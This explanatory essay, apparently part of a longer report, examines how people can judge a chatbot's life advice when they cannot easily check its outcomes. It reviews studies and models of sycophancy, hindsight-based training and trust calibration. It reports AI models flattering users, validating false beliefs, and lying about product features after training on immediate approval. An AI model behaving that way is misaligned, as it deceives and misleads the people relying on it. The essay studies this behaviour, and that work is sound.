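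People resisted the advice less when it came from a computer program, and Kamijo and colleagues suggest that automated advice could ease the dilemma. But the groups with a program had only about 20 people each, and the researchers had told participants exactly how it worked, which chatbot users don't know. The program's advantage in compliance was also larger when it was biased, so some of the extra compliance was unwarranted.

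The biased advisor in the game can be recognised because it always recommends the same option. A sycophantic chatbot recommends whatever the user wants, so the sign of its bias is that its answer changes too easily. If the woman mentions a tax bill and the chatbot switches from "open the café" to "wait a year", it has probably responded to the new fact. If she then says only that she is disappointed and it switches back, she has learned that its earlier answer depended on her mood, and its new one probably does too.

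## Ratings at the time and results afterwards

The argument's fourth premise is that sycophantic advice makes a better impression than other advice but leads to worse results. To test this, researchers need to know what people thought of the advice when they got it and how things went later. Few studies have recorded both, and each measured a different kind of result, from mood three weeks later to the profits of small shops.

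### Following advice without feeling better

The most direct evidence on personal advice comes from the trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025 they recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about a personal problem in that area. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

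Eight of the groups discussed the problem, one for each combination of three settings: whether GPT-4o was instructed to put safety first, whether it was instructed to suggest concrete steps, and whether it could see the participant's earlier answers. The ninth group talked about hobbies instead, and GPT-4o was instructed only to stay on that subject.

About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the hobby group. Nobody had told GPT-4o to give advice about hobbies, but it made about four suggestions in every ten exchanges. Some people probably tried a walk or recipe it suggested. Others may have said yes because they thought the researchers expected it, or counted something they would have done anyway.

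This makes the figure of 75.6% hard to interpret. In the extreme case, nobody in the hobby group really followed any advice, and people in the advice groups were just as likely to say yes falsely. The true share in the advice groups would then be about 40%, since 59.5% of the other 60% would also have said yes. The real figure is probably between 40% and 76%, which is still a lot of people acting on one short conversation.

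People were about as likely to follow the advice when the stakes were high. More than 60% said they had followed advice that an automatic grader classed as high-stakes, and 62% of those who rated their own problem as very severe said they had followed the advice they received. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a possible failure of calibration, but following high-stakes advice isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, someone with chest pain should probably follow advice to see a doctor.

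GPT-4o also graded its own messages from the trial's conversations for sycophancy, and Luettgau and colleagues report no evidence that overall sycophancy was related to whether people followed the advice. They estimate the relationship at 0.30, but the interval they give, −0.05 to 0.13, doesn't contain that estimate. They seem to have swapped its upper limit with that of the neighbouring result, for how actively users took part (0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.64). If so, the correct interval for sycophancy is −0.05 to 0.64, which is compatible with either no relationship or quite a strong one.

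In an unplanned analysis, they then looked at each component of sycophancy separately. People were more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot flattered them (0.42) or seemed to be seeking their approval (0.47). Flattery may not be the cause, because people who draw it out of a chatbot may also be readier to do what the chatbot suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people to a sycophantic AI at random, and they found stronger intentions to act among those who used it. In the British trial, intentions strongly predicted what people later said they had done. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that flattery increases reliance.

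People in the British trial were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. A chatbot that only repeated the woman's own opinion about the café couldn't surprise her, so agreement can't be the only thing that gets people to act.

The advice made no lasting difference to how people felt. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to −0.02 on the researchers' combined measure of well-being (interval −0.07 to 0.04). The hobby group had started with the same kinds of problem, so the comparison is a fair test of whether discussing one's problem with GPT-4o helped more than discussing something else with it.

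Yet people who followed the advice thought it had helped. On a five-point scale of how much better it made them feel, they rated it about one point higher than people who hadn't followed it. The gap was just as large for advice about hobbies. Followers' measured well-being had also improved more than other people's, and this difference was at least as large in the hobby group. The most likely explanation is confounding, since people who are ready to make a change may both follow advice and start to feel better. If the woman notices that her friends who listen to their chatbots are thriving, the same confounding may be the reason.

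These results don't show that GPT-4o's advice was bad. The researchers used a second model to block harmful messages, but only 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful. Three weeks is also too short to see the benefits of a career change, and good advice doesn't always make people feel better. For example, warning the woman that five months of savings is too little to open a café could protect her money but leave her upset that week.

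### Thumbs up, then regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, used Claude models to sort the conversations so that nobody had to read them. They were looking for what they call disempowerment potential, which is the potential for a chatbot to distort a user's beliefs about reality, make value judgments for the user, or take over actions that ought to express the user's own values.

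Suppose the woman's husband has doubts about the café. If the chatbot assures her that he is secretly jealous, it may distort her beliefs. If it calls him a toxic partner, it is making a value judgment for her. If it writes the angry message she sends him, it has taken over an action.

Severe cases were rare, from about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs to about 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. Where beliefs were at risk, the most common cause was sycophantic validation of what the user already thought, and outright fabrication was much less common.

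Sharma and colleagues took ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. If users seemed to have acted on the AI's value judgments or sent messages it had drafted, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average. Some wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". But if users had adopted a false belief, the share stayed above average, even though some then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

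This seems to fit the fourth premise, which predicts approval first and regret once the results arrive, but part of the pattern comes from how the researchers identified these cases. The classifier often labelled an action harmful because the user expressed regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. It also identified adopted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. A user who sent a drafted message and was pleased with it would not have counted as harmed. The figures therefore don't measure how often people come to regret acting on Claude's advice.

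The result for false beliefs still matters because it shows a limit of any rating system. A user who doesn't know she has been misled has no reason to complain. If the chatbot wrongly convinces the woman that her husband is jealous, she may be grateful for years.

The people who press the rating buttons are also not typical users. Anthropic points out that people tend to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad. As a result, two groups of users could be equally satisfied but give different ratings. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, whether or not they are emotionally attached to the AI. Suppose also that unattached users are four times as likely to press a button when dissatisfied as when satisfied, while attached users, who are more forgiving, are only twice as likely. Thumbs-up would then make up 50% of the ratings from unattached users and 67% of those from attached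 users.

Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so the pattern doesn't arise just because people rate relationship advice more kindly than computer code. They could not rule out differences between users within a subject, or know how the same users would have rated a less obliging answer. The classifier is also imperfect. It came within one level of human judges more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

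### Asking the same people again

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by having people rate a conversation twice, once right away and once after they have had time to use the answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports a small study that did this. It collected 182 real conversations, and participants rated 71 of them both times. When their trust in an answer changed, it usually fell, and trust was the only rating to change significantly (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested several ratings and one could easily reach significance by chance.

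The reasons people gave are more useful. Some had run the AI's code or tried an idea it suggested, some had checked a claim, and others had remembered something about their situation that they had overlooked. Most of these results arrive within hours or days. The woman could revise her opinion of the chatbot's lease summary this way, but not her opinion of its verdict on the café.

People's opinion of a chatbot can also rise without clear evidence that its advice has worked. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over repeated sessions with a chatbot and found that they rated it as slightly more competent over time, whether or not it personalised its answers. Their ratings of how appropriate its answers were did not change. They may have learned to ask better questions, or they may just have got used to the chatbot.

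### Shopkeepers with an AI mentor

Profits are a firmer result than mood, and the woman would use them to judge her café. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 people running small businesses in Kenya, from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. About half, chosen at random, received a GPT-4-based assistant they could message on WhatsApp. The others received business training guides, which hardly anyone used. Everyone reported their sales and profits three times before the experiment began and up to four times in the two months afterwards.

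The version published in Management Science, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, has the final figures. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on sales and profits. But it made results nearly 10% worse for owners whose businesses had been performing below the median, and may have made them more than 15% better for those above it. The gain for the stronger owners was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the difference between the two groups, which the researchers had planned to test, was (p = 0.01).

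The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to use different parts of it. According to the 2024 version, weaker owners were especially likely to pick generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising. Stronger owners found suggestions that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. Choosing well mattered a lot because the average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions.

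The assistant was therefore a good advisor for some people and a poor one for others. Someone who can't tell which of its suggestions fit her business may do worse with it than without it, even if the best suggestion is among them. Other people's results are also a poor guide to whether it will help her. If the owner of a successful bakery tells her that a chatbot transformed his business, his own judgment may explain part of the improvement.

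The weaker owners may not have noticed any of this. In the surveys, owners rated the quality and relevance of the advice they received. Otis and colleagues found no consistent effect of the assistant on these ratings, overall or within the weaker and stronger groups. The questions covered advice from every source, so they only roughly measure what owners thought of the AI. Still, the assistant's effect is clearer in the weaker owners' financial results than in their ratings of the advice.

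The loss would have been hard for any one owner to see. Average monthly profits in the group without the assistant rose by about 28% between the earlier surveys and the later ones. If an owner's profits would have risen that much anyway, and bad advice then cut them by a tenth, she would still see a rise of about 15% and might well credit the assistant for it. The researchers could detect the loss only because they had a comparison group from which to estimate what profits would have been without the assistant.

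The study supports only half of the fourth premise. It shows that people can lose money by acting on AI advice without clearly thinking less of the advice. But it didn't measure flattery, and the harm seems to have come from generic suggestions. The owners reported their own profits, which are easy to get wrong, though both groups reported them the same way.

### How approval gets into training

The gap between ratings and results can mislead the user who gave the ratings, and it can affect every user if a company trains its model on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers. The company often uses these judgments to train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict which answers people will like. It then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues note that companies now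 use other training signals too, but that human feedback is still central and most of it records short-term preferences.

Large numbers of ratings make this problem worse. A single user's ratings are so noisy that she can hardly tell what she is rewarding, but a company can average out the noise. Suppose a little more praise raises the share of thumbs-up from 80% to 82%. The method that gave 265 results earlier shows that a company would need about 4,200 ratings to detect this, which a popular chatbot could collect quickly. But averaging doesn't remove the errors that users systematically make when they rate at bedtime.

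A preference model need not copy all of its users' mistakes, though. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices had little effect on how common disempowering answers were. It didn't strongly favour such answers, as users' raw thumbs ratings suggest they do, but it didn't select against them either. The prompts were artificial and the grader was inconsistent, so this is only a rough test.

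### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested training a chatbot on ratings given after the results instead of before them. They argue that a user who rates advice straight away is rating how she expects things to go, and that the chatbot has just influenced that expectation.

They define two quantities to describe this. In words:

foresight value = average utility over the outcomes the user expects after the conversation

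hindsight value = average utility over the outcomes that a separate model of the world predicts

Utility here means how well the result serves what the user wants. In their main test, a shopper needs a product with a particular feature and asks a chatbot about three options. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying something that lacks the feature has a utility of −1. If the product has the feature, its utility depends on the price:

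utility = lowest price of any product with the feature / price paid

A shopper who pays $1,600 for a television when another one with the feature costs $1,000 therefore gets 0.625.

Suppose the shopper needs 8K resolution and none of the three televisions has it. A dishonest chatbot says the first one does, and she is 95% sure it is right. If she thinks that television is the only suitable one, her foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. An honest chatbot says none of them will do, so she buys nothing and expects 0. Ratings given at that moment favour the dishonest chatbot. In hindsight, its advice is worth −1, while the honest chatbot's is still worth 0.

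Companies can't wait years for the results before collecting ratings, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm just to get better ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the results. After the user decides, a language model predicts the likely results, and only then is the rating given. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

An imperfect simulation can still remove the reward for deception. The simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't improve its score by making her more hopeful. When the researchers replaced their large simulator with a much smaller and less accurate model, the trained chatbot's average utility was still 0.12, down from 0.18.

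### What each kind of training did

Liang and colleagues trained small models from Meta's Llama family on 10,000 comparisons for each task, using a larger Llama model to simulate both the customer and the world. In one of the main tests, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility fell to −0.71. Only buying a product without the required feature gives negative utility, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have done so, and on average the customers would have done better by buying nothing.

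Training on ratings given after the simulated results produced lower satisfaction (0.41) but a utility of 0.18. Chatbots trained to recommend restaurants and online courses showed a similar pattern.

They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a list of products and a requirement, and could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the service immediately. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

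| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the result (out of 5) | Rating after the result (out of 5) | Average utility | Regret rate, based on returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated results | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before people knew the result, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one, and might have chosen the other by a narrow margin.

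However, first impressions were sometimes informative. People who were more satisfied at the time with the chatbot trained on hindsight also tended to have made better purchases (p = 0.0005), while satisfaction with the other chatbot had no significant relationship with utility (p = 0.47). A good impression can be fair evidence about an advisor, but not once the advisor has been trained to make one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start to optimise for it.

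This means the third premise of the five-step argument is harmful mainly in combination with the fourth. The woman could reasonably judge a new neighbour by how sensible his advice about the café sounds. She has less reason to judge a chatbot that way, because its makers may have spent years adjusting it to sound sensible to people like her.

### From televisions to life decisions

Liang and colleagues' results are strong evidence that training on immediate approval can produce a pleasing but harmful advisor, but they don't show how much this has happened with today's chatbots. The study used models from 2023 and 2024 that are tiny by current standards, and trained them on a single kind of rating, whereas companies combine several training signals.

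The dishonest chatbot lied about products, which isn't quite the same as flattering customers. A separate test measured how much a model's answers change with the user's stated preferences. Hindsight training reduced the score from 68.5% to 66.7%, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 70.0%. These differences are in the expected direction but small, so Liang and colleagues have much better evidence about false claims than about sycophancy.

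A television's resolution is also easy to check on the day it arrives. In their mathematical analysis, the researchers show that a hindsight rating gets closer to the full value of the advice as the rater sees more of what follows. If each period counts for a fixed fraction, γ, of the one before, then after n periods the largest possible error, as a share of the whole range, is

γ^n

If each year of the woman's life counts for 90% as much as the year before, a rating after three years could miss up to 73% of what is at stake, because 0.9^3 = 0.73. Waiting about 20 years would reduce this to 12%. These are worst cases, since a café's first three years are some evidence of how its next three will go, but they show why a method that works for shopping may not work for careers and marriages. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages over a long period will need more elaborate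 simulations.

For such decisions, the simulator's accuracy would also matter because the chatbot will learn the simulator's errors, even those that give it no reason to deceive anyone. If the simulator wrongly has nine in ten cafés succeed, a chatbot trained on it will sincerely recommend opening cafés. Hindsight ratings can also introduce outcome bias, though this should do less harm in training than it does to a single owner, because luck tends to even out over thousands of simulated cafés.

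More recent work has made training with hindsight more practical by shortening the wait. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as the hindsight. The model rereads the conversation with that message included and recalculates how likely it would be to write each word of its original answer. Training then discourages the words that have become less likely. If a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a paragraph, and complains, the model can learn from the complaint without the user having to rate the answer.

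This method works well when the chatbot misunderstands an instruction, because the user knows at once that the answer was wrong. For life advice, the user's next message is still only an immediate reaction. If the chatbot tells the woman that her savings won't last and she replies that she had hoped for more support, this method could treat the warning as a mistake. If she ever writes about the café's third year, it will probably be in a different conversation with a different model.

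## How far to rely on an advisor whose record says little

The woman with the café plan has to decide whether to follow her chatbot's advice even though she can't find out how good the chatbot is. If wrongly following the advice would be as bad as wrongly ignoring it, she should go with whichever is more likely to be right, the advice or her own judgment. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI advisors that help people spot lies, starts from the same rule. To apply it, she needs to estimate both the chatbot's ability and her own.

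### When to defer

Suppose 56% of the decisions she makes on her own end well. As before, decisions that follow a good chatbot's advice end well 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a poor one, and she thinks she is equally likely to have either. If she defers to it, the share of her decisions she can expect to end well is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 50% = 55%

So when she and the chatbot disagree, she should keep to her own choice.

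Now suppose she follows the chatbot's advice anyway on five small matters and all five end well. Her confidence that it is good rises to 71%, which raises the expected success rate of its advice to about 57%, so she should now defer to it. Deferring raises her success rate by four percentage points if the chatbot is good and lowers it by six if it is poor, so she should defer once she is more than 60% confident that it is good. Three good results in a row are enough to pass that threshold, but a poor chatbot also produces three in a row one time in eight.

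Her two options were nearly equal, so it is reasonable for weak evidence to reverse her decision, even if that evidence reflects a little luck. She can expect only about one more good outcome in 90 decisions from the change. She would be wrong, though, to take the reversal as proof that the chatbot was good and stop checking what it told her.

Her own success rate of 56% is as hard to measure as the chatbot's, and she may well overestimate it. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked people to work out which of three contestants in an old television game show was telling the truth. Participants paired with the most accurate AI were on average about 60% confident in their own guesses, but only 37% of those guesses were right. Someone who overrates herself that much will reject advice she should take.

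She can also use the advice without deferring to it. Suppose each decision has one right answer, the chatbot's mistakes are independent of hers, and she hasn't revealed which way she leans. If the chatbot agrees with her, her chance of being right rises from 56% to 61%. If it disagrees, her chance falls to 51%. So a disagreement is a good reason to find out more before deciding, even when she shouldn't simply follow the chatbot's recommendation.

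### High stakes and reversible steps

The rule changes when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Compared with staying in her job, the woman should open the café only if

chance of success > loss if it fails / (loss if it fails + gain if it succeeds)

If failure would cost her twice as much as success would bring, opening is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 67%. Suppose she starts at 56%, and a chatbot that doesn't know her preference recommends opening. Her estimate should rise to 61%, or to 66% if she is certain that the chatbot is a good one. Both are below 67%, so more evidence about the chatbot wouldn't help, and she needs better evidence about the café.

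A reversible first step can provide that evidence. Suppose success would earn her £100,000 and failure would cost her £200,000. With a 61% chance of success, she should expect to lose about £17,000 by opening straight away. But she could first spend £10,000 running a market stall for a season. If the stall's results correctly predict whether the café would succeed 80% of the time, and she opens the café only if the stall does well, she can expect to gain about £23,000 after paying for the stall. A chatbot that suggests the stall is more useful than one that answers yes or no, and she can see why the stall is a good idea without having to trust the chatbot.

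She can follow advice on opening hours or the sandwich menu more freely, because a mistake costs little and she can undo it.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Philosophers call her difficulty the novice/expert problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone who knows too little about a subject to rely on her own opinions can reasonably trust one expert over another. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

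A novice usually can't check the specialist claims in an argument, but Goldman thinks she can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. He is warier of speed and polish, which a skilled debater can have without knowing the subject. Chatbots are quick and polished on nearly every subject, so these qualities are almost no evidence of what they know. The woman could give one chatbot's case for the café to another, ask for objections, and see whether the first can answer them. This test would mislead her if the first chatbot gave in to any objection, however weak. She will learn more from the parts she can check herself, such as whether the rent figures add up.

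Agreement among experts is evidence only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert adds something only if

chance that the second agrees when the first is right > chance that the second agrees when the first is wrong

A guru's devoted follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the agreement of one follower, or a thousand, is no evidence that the guru is right. If two chatbots are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, they have a 69% chance of being right when they agree. If the second chatbot copies the first one's answer half the time, the chance is only 63%.

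Chatbots make some of the same mistakes. In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools. According to Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, three of them overlooked that some broadband providers haven't signed up to a voluntary code on speeds. Users can also create false agreement. If the woman tells three sycophantic chatbots that she longs to open a café, their approval only repeats her own opinion.

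Exam scores and consumer ratings are the closest things a chatbot has to credentials. In the September test, Perplexity came first with 71%, while ChatGPT, the most widely used, came fifth with 64%. When Which? later tested five free tools on 15 money questions, Perplexity and ChatGPT tied for last with 60%. The questions and products had changed, and Google objected that 15 questions were too few. A rating may therefore be of little use for predicting how well a chatbot will handle another subject, or how well the next model will perform. Ratings also mostly measure knowledge, not willingness to disagree with the user.

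An expert's interests can distort their advice even when they are sincere. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies have commercial interests too. When Which? asked Microsoft's Copilot how to sell a home quickly, the answer included a paid link to a site offering to buy the home for cash, which often means a lower price. Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, reports that the economist Tim de Silva found the index funds recommended by AI models reasonable but warned that the models' makers may have an incentive to promote certain products.

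The woman can watch for paid links, but a chatbot's tendency to please her is harder to spot. Goldman points out that outsiders have particular trouble detecting a bias that affects a whole field. Sycophancy may be such a bias, since many companies train their models partly on users' approval.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only an expert can make today may be easy for anyone to check later. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Questions with many possible answers are especially useful, because a lucky guess is unlikely. Suppose the woman's espresso machine breaks and the chatbot correctly names the faulty part out of 50. If a good advisor would do this 80% of the time and a poor one would have to guess, this one success should raise her confidence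 that the chatbot is a good advisor from 50% to 98%.

She has only two options, opening the café or not, and she will wait years to learn how one of them turns out. Goldman also notes that a repair proves an expert's skill only if the system recovers faster than it would have untreated, and she can't see how her life would have gone without the advice. So the kind of evidence he rates highest works well for judging advice about coffee machines, but poorly for judging career advice.

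### Asking from the opposite side

She can test for sycophancy without waiting for results by asking the same question again while posing as someone who would rather keep the job. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot would reverse its advice 80% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. One reversal then raises the chance that her chatbot is sycophantic from 50% to 89%. That is slightly stronger evidence than the nine consecutive failed decisions in the earlier example.

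If she is asking about a quarrel with her husband, she can ask again and describe it from his side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats siding with both people as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgments. Describing his side may also bring up things the first answer left out. In an experiment with real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often and was much less likely to encourage users to consider that person's view.

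One exchange may not be enough. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, found only modest differences between the first replies to the original and reversed perspectives, but the gap widened as the conversations continued. The woman should therefore ask a few follow-up questions in both versions. She should also repeat the test, because chatbots' answers vary by chance. A reporter for Which? asked ChatGPT the same question about savings accounts several times and got different information each time.

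She should also compare the risks each answer mentions, because she may miss quieter forms of flattery if she compares only the verdicts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes several, including leaving out an uncomfortable risk, matching the user's certainty, and deferring to the user when the model should challenge her. If the chatbot warns her that the rent could double only when she sounds reluctant, she has evidence that it adjusts its warnings to her attitude, and she has learned of a possible risk to the café.

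### Hiding a preference

Some of the ChatGPT users whose posts Noshin and colleagues studied had learned to ask open questions that didn't hint at the answer they wanted. Neutral wording can make a model much less likely to just agree with the user. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a model on topics where it tended to agree with whichever side the user took. The model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt had a casual, friendly framing, 5% when the framing was neutral, and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. But without the friendly framing, the model declined to endorse either side, so the user got no verdict.

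Telling a chatbot not to flatter seems less dependable than leaving out of the prompt anything it could flatter. *SWAY* (2026) tested an instruction not to be sycophantic and found that it helped somewhat with some models, often changed little, and made other models more sycophantic.

A preference can be hard to hide. *Sweet Talkers* found that the perspective a question implied mattered more than its grammatical form, so turning "I want to open a café" into a question won't help if the details reveal what she wants. A chatbot with a memory may already have a record of it, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that context from a user's interactions often makes models more sycophantic. A new conversation with the memory switched off is a fairer test.

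When the woman leaves her hopes out of the prompt, she should still include her rent, savings and tax bill. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts with full financial details and a request to act in the user's best interest produced better advice on spending and saving. Her dislike of office work is harder to handle, because it matters to the decision but also reveals which answer she wants. She could leave it out, ask only how likely the café is to survive, and weigh her wishes herself.

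### Writing down forecasts

One large decision contains many smaller predictions. The woman could ask for the probability that her licence will arrive within eight weeks, that the fit-out will stay within budget, or that she will have 60 customers a day by the third month. She should write down her own estimates before asking, then score each forecast when the result is known:

score = (probability − result)²

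A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability it gave and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a chatbot gives a licence a 90% chance of arriving on time and a user gives it 60%, the chatbot scores 0.01 and the user 0.16 if it arrives on time. If it doesn't, the chatbot scores 0.81 and the user 0.36. Their average scores over many forecasts show whose judgment to prefer on such questions.

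She can also check whether the chatbot exaggerates, for example whether events it calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time or only 60%. She would need about 20 results for this, by the same method that gave 265 earlier, and she might collect that many while fitting out the café. A written record also protects her from hindsight bias.

Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to correct for an AI's exaggerated confidence if they get immediate feedback. The pattern in their experiment was unusually clear, since an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. They expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. So the woman may learn to read "90%" as "60%" in predictions about licences and deliveries, but not in predictions about how she will feel about the café in five years.

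### Trust that carries over between tasks

The quickest test is for the woman to ask a question whose answer she already knows. The consumer group Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, when the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot noticed the mistake. She could put a similar error in a question about her lease and see within seconds whether the chatbot catches it. If it does, she may make the mistake of trusting it more on unrelated questions.

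In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults use an AI for three tasks in random order. The AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

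Participants carried some of their belief in the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher their belief was at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished a task thinking the AI was right 90% of the time would start the next about 18 to 24 points higher than someone who finished at 30%.

Part of this pattern may arise because trusting people give high estimates throughout. But when the researchers left people's earlier estimates out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's starting beliefs on the next. Since the order was random, some trust probably carried over.

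Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. A system that is good at one task is often good at others, and participants could not have known that the researchers had set each accuracy separately. But a chatbot's skill with lease clauses gives the woman little reason to trust its approval of the café.

Participants also changed their beliefs within each task only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. If a missed error should lower the woman's confidence by 20 points, she might lower it by only 10. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people overreacted to lucky streaks. Perhaps people react about equally to weak and strong evidence, so they overreact when it is weak and underreact when it is strong.

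Test questions are more useful when they resemble the decision. The woman could describe, without naming them, 25 local cafés that opened five years ago and ask which survived. By the earlier calculation, about 25 answers can distinguish an advisor who is right 80% of the time from one who guesses. She would need details of the cafés that closed, and the chatbot might recognise some from old reviews. The test also can't detect flattery, because she has no stake in those cafés.

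### Publishing an AI's accuracy

Companies or independent testers could measure an AI's accuracy and publish it. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested whether this information helps in their game-show experiment. Each of 545 people read five transcripts, guessed who was truthful, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. They told about half the participants the AI's score. The table shows how often people switched and how much their accuracy changed from their first guesses.

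| AI's accuracy | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score shown | Change in accuracy, score hidden | Change in accuracy, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | no real change |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

Participants expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever of the three versions they had, so they relied on all three about equally when the score was hidden. Showing the score made no difference to reliance on the best AI, which was as accurate as they expected, but reduced reliance on the other two. This fits the decision rule, under which learning an AI's true accuracy changes whether someone should rely on it only if she had wrongly thought it more or less accurate than herself. The two-point changes were not statistically significant.

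The benefit of disclosure is less certain than the table suggests. People with the worst AI finished with about the same accuracy whether they knew its score (25%) or not (26%). Disclosure appears to help only when final accuracy is compared with first guesses, which were slightly worse in the group that later saw the score. Disclosure also didn't make people follow the rule closely. Some still switched to the answer of an AI they knew was right only 20% of the time, when picking a contestant at random would have been right 33% of the time. People with the best AI finished at 46% to 48%, although they could have reached 60% by always following it.

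Participants also learned the AI's exact score on the five transcripts in front of them, but nobody could give the woman such a score for her decision. At best, she could get an average over other people's questions, probably from an earlier model.

### Pooling results from many users

A company could ask a million users how their decisions turned out. This would solve the problem of noise, because good and bad luck tend to even out, but it wouldn't solve confounding. If someone compares the users of two chatbots, then

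difference in results = effect of the advice + difference between the users + chance

Only the last term shrinks as more people take part. Suppose chatbot A's advice makes decisions end well two percentage points less often than chatbot B's, but A attracts careful planners, whose decisions end well seven points more often whatever advice they get. On average, A's users' decisions will then end well five points more often. With 100 users of each chatbot, the difference typically varies by about seven points through chance, so nobody could conclude much. With a million of each, it varies by less than a tenth of a point, and anyone who ignored how the users differed would be almost certain that the worse chatbot was better.

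Adjusting for users' age, income and savings would help, but only with differences the company had measured. The results would also be incomplete if people whose cafés had closed were less likely to reply.

Random assignment removes differences between groups of users, except those due to chance. Choukhmane and colleagues used it to find out why AI advised men to hold more of their savings in shares than it advised women to hold. Men and women had written different questions, so the researchers couldn't tell from the original answers whether the model was responding to the questions or to the person's sex. They took questions that didn't reveal the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or a similar label at random. About a third of the difference in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from the label and two thirds from what people had written.

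A company could randomly assign users to two versions of its chatbot in the same way. If one version led to good outcomes two percentage points more often than the other, the company would need roughly 13,500 decisions with each version to identify the better one with a 5% chance of error. A popular chatbot could easily reach that number. But the company would still have to wait years for the results of large decisions, and by then it would probably have replaced both versions. The trial would also measure only the average effect, and an average near zero can hide losses for some people and possible gains for others, as it did among the Kenyan shopkeepers.

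### Grading the advice itself

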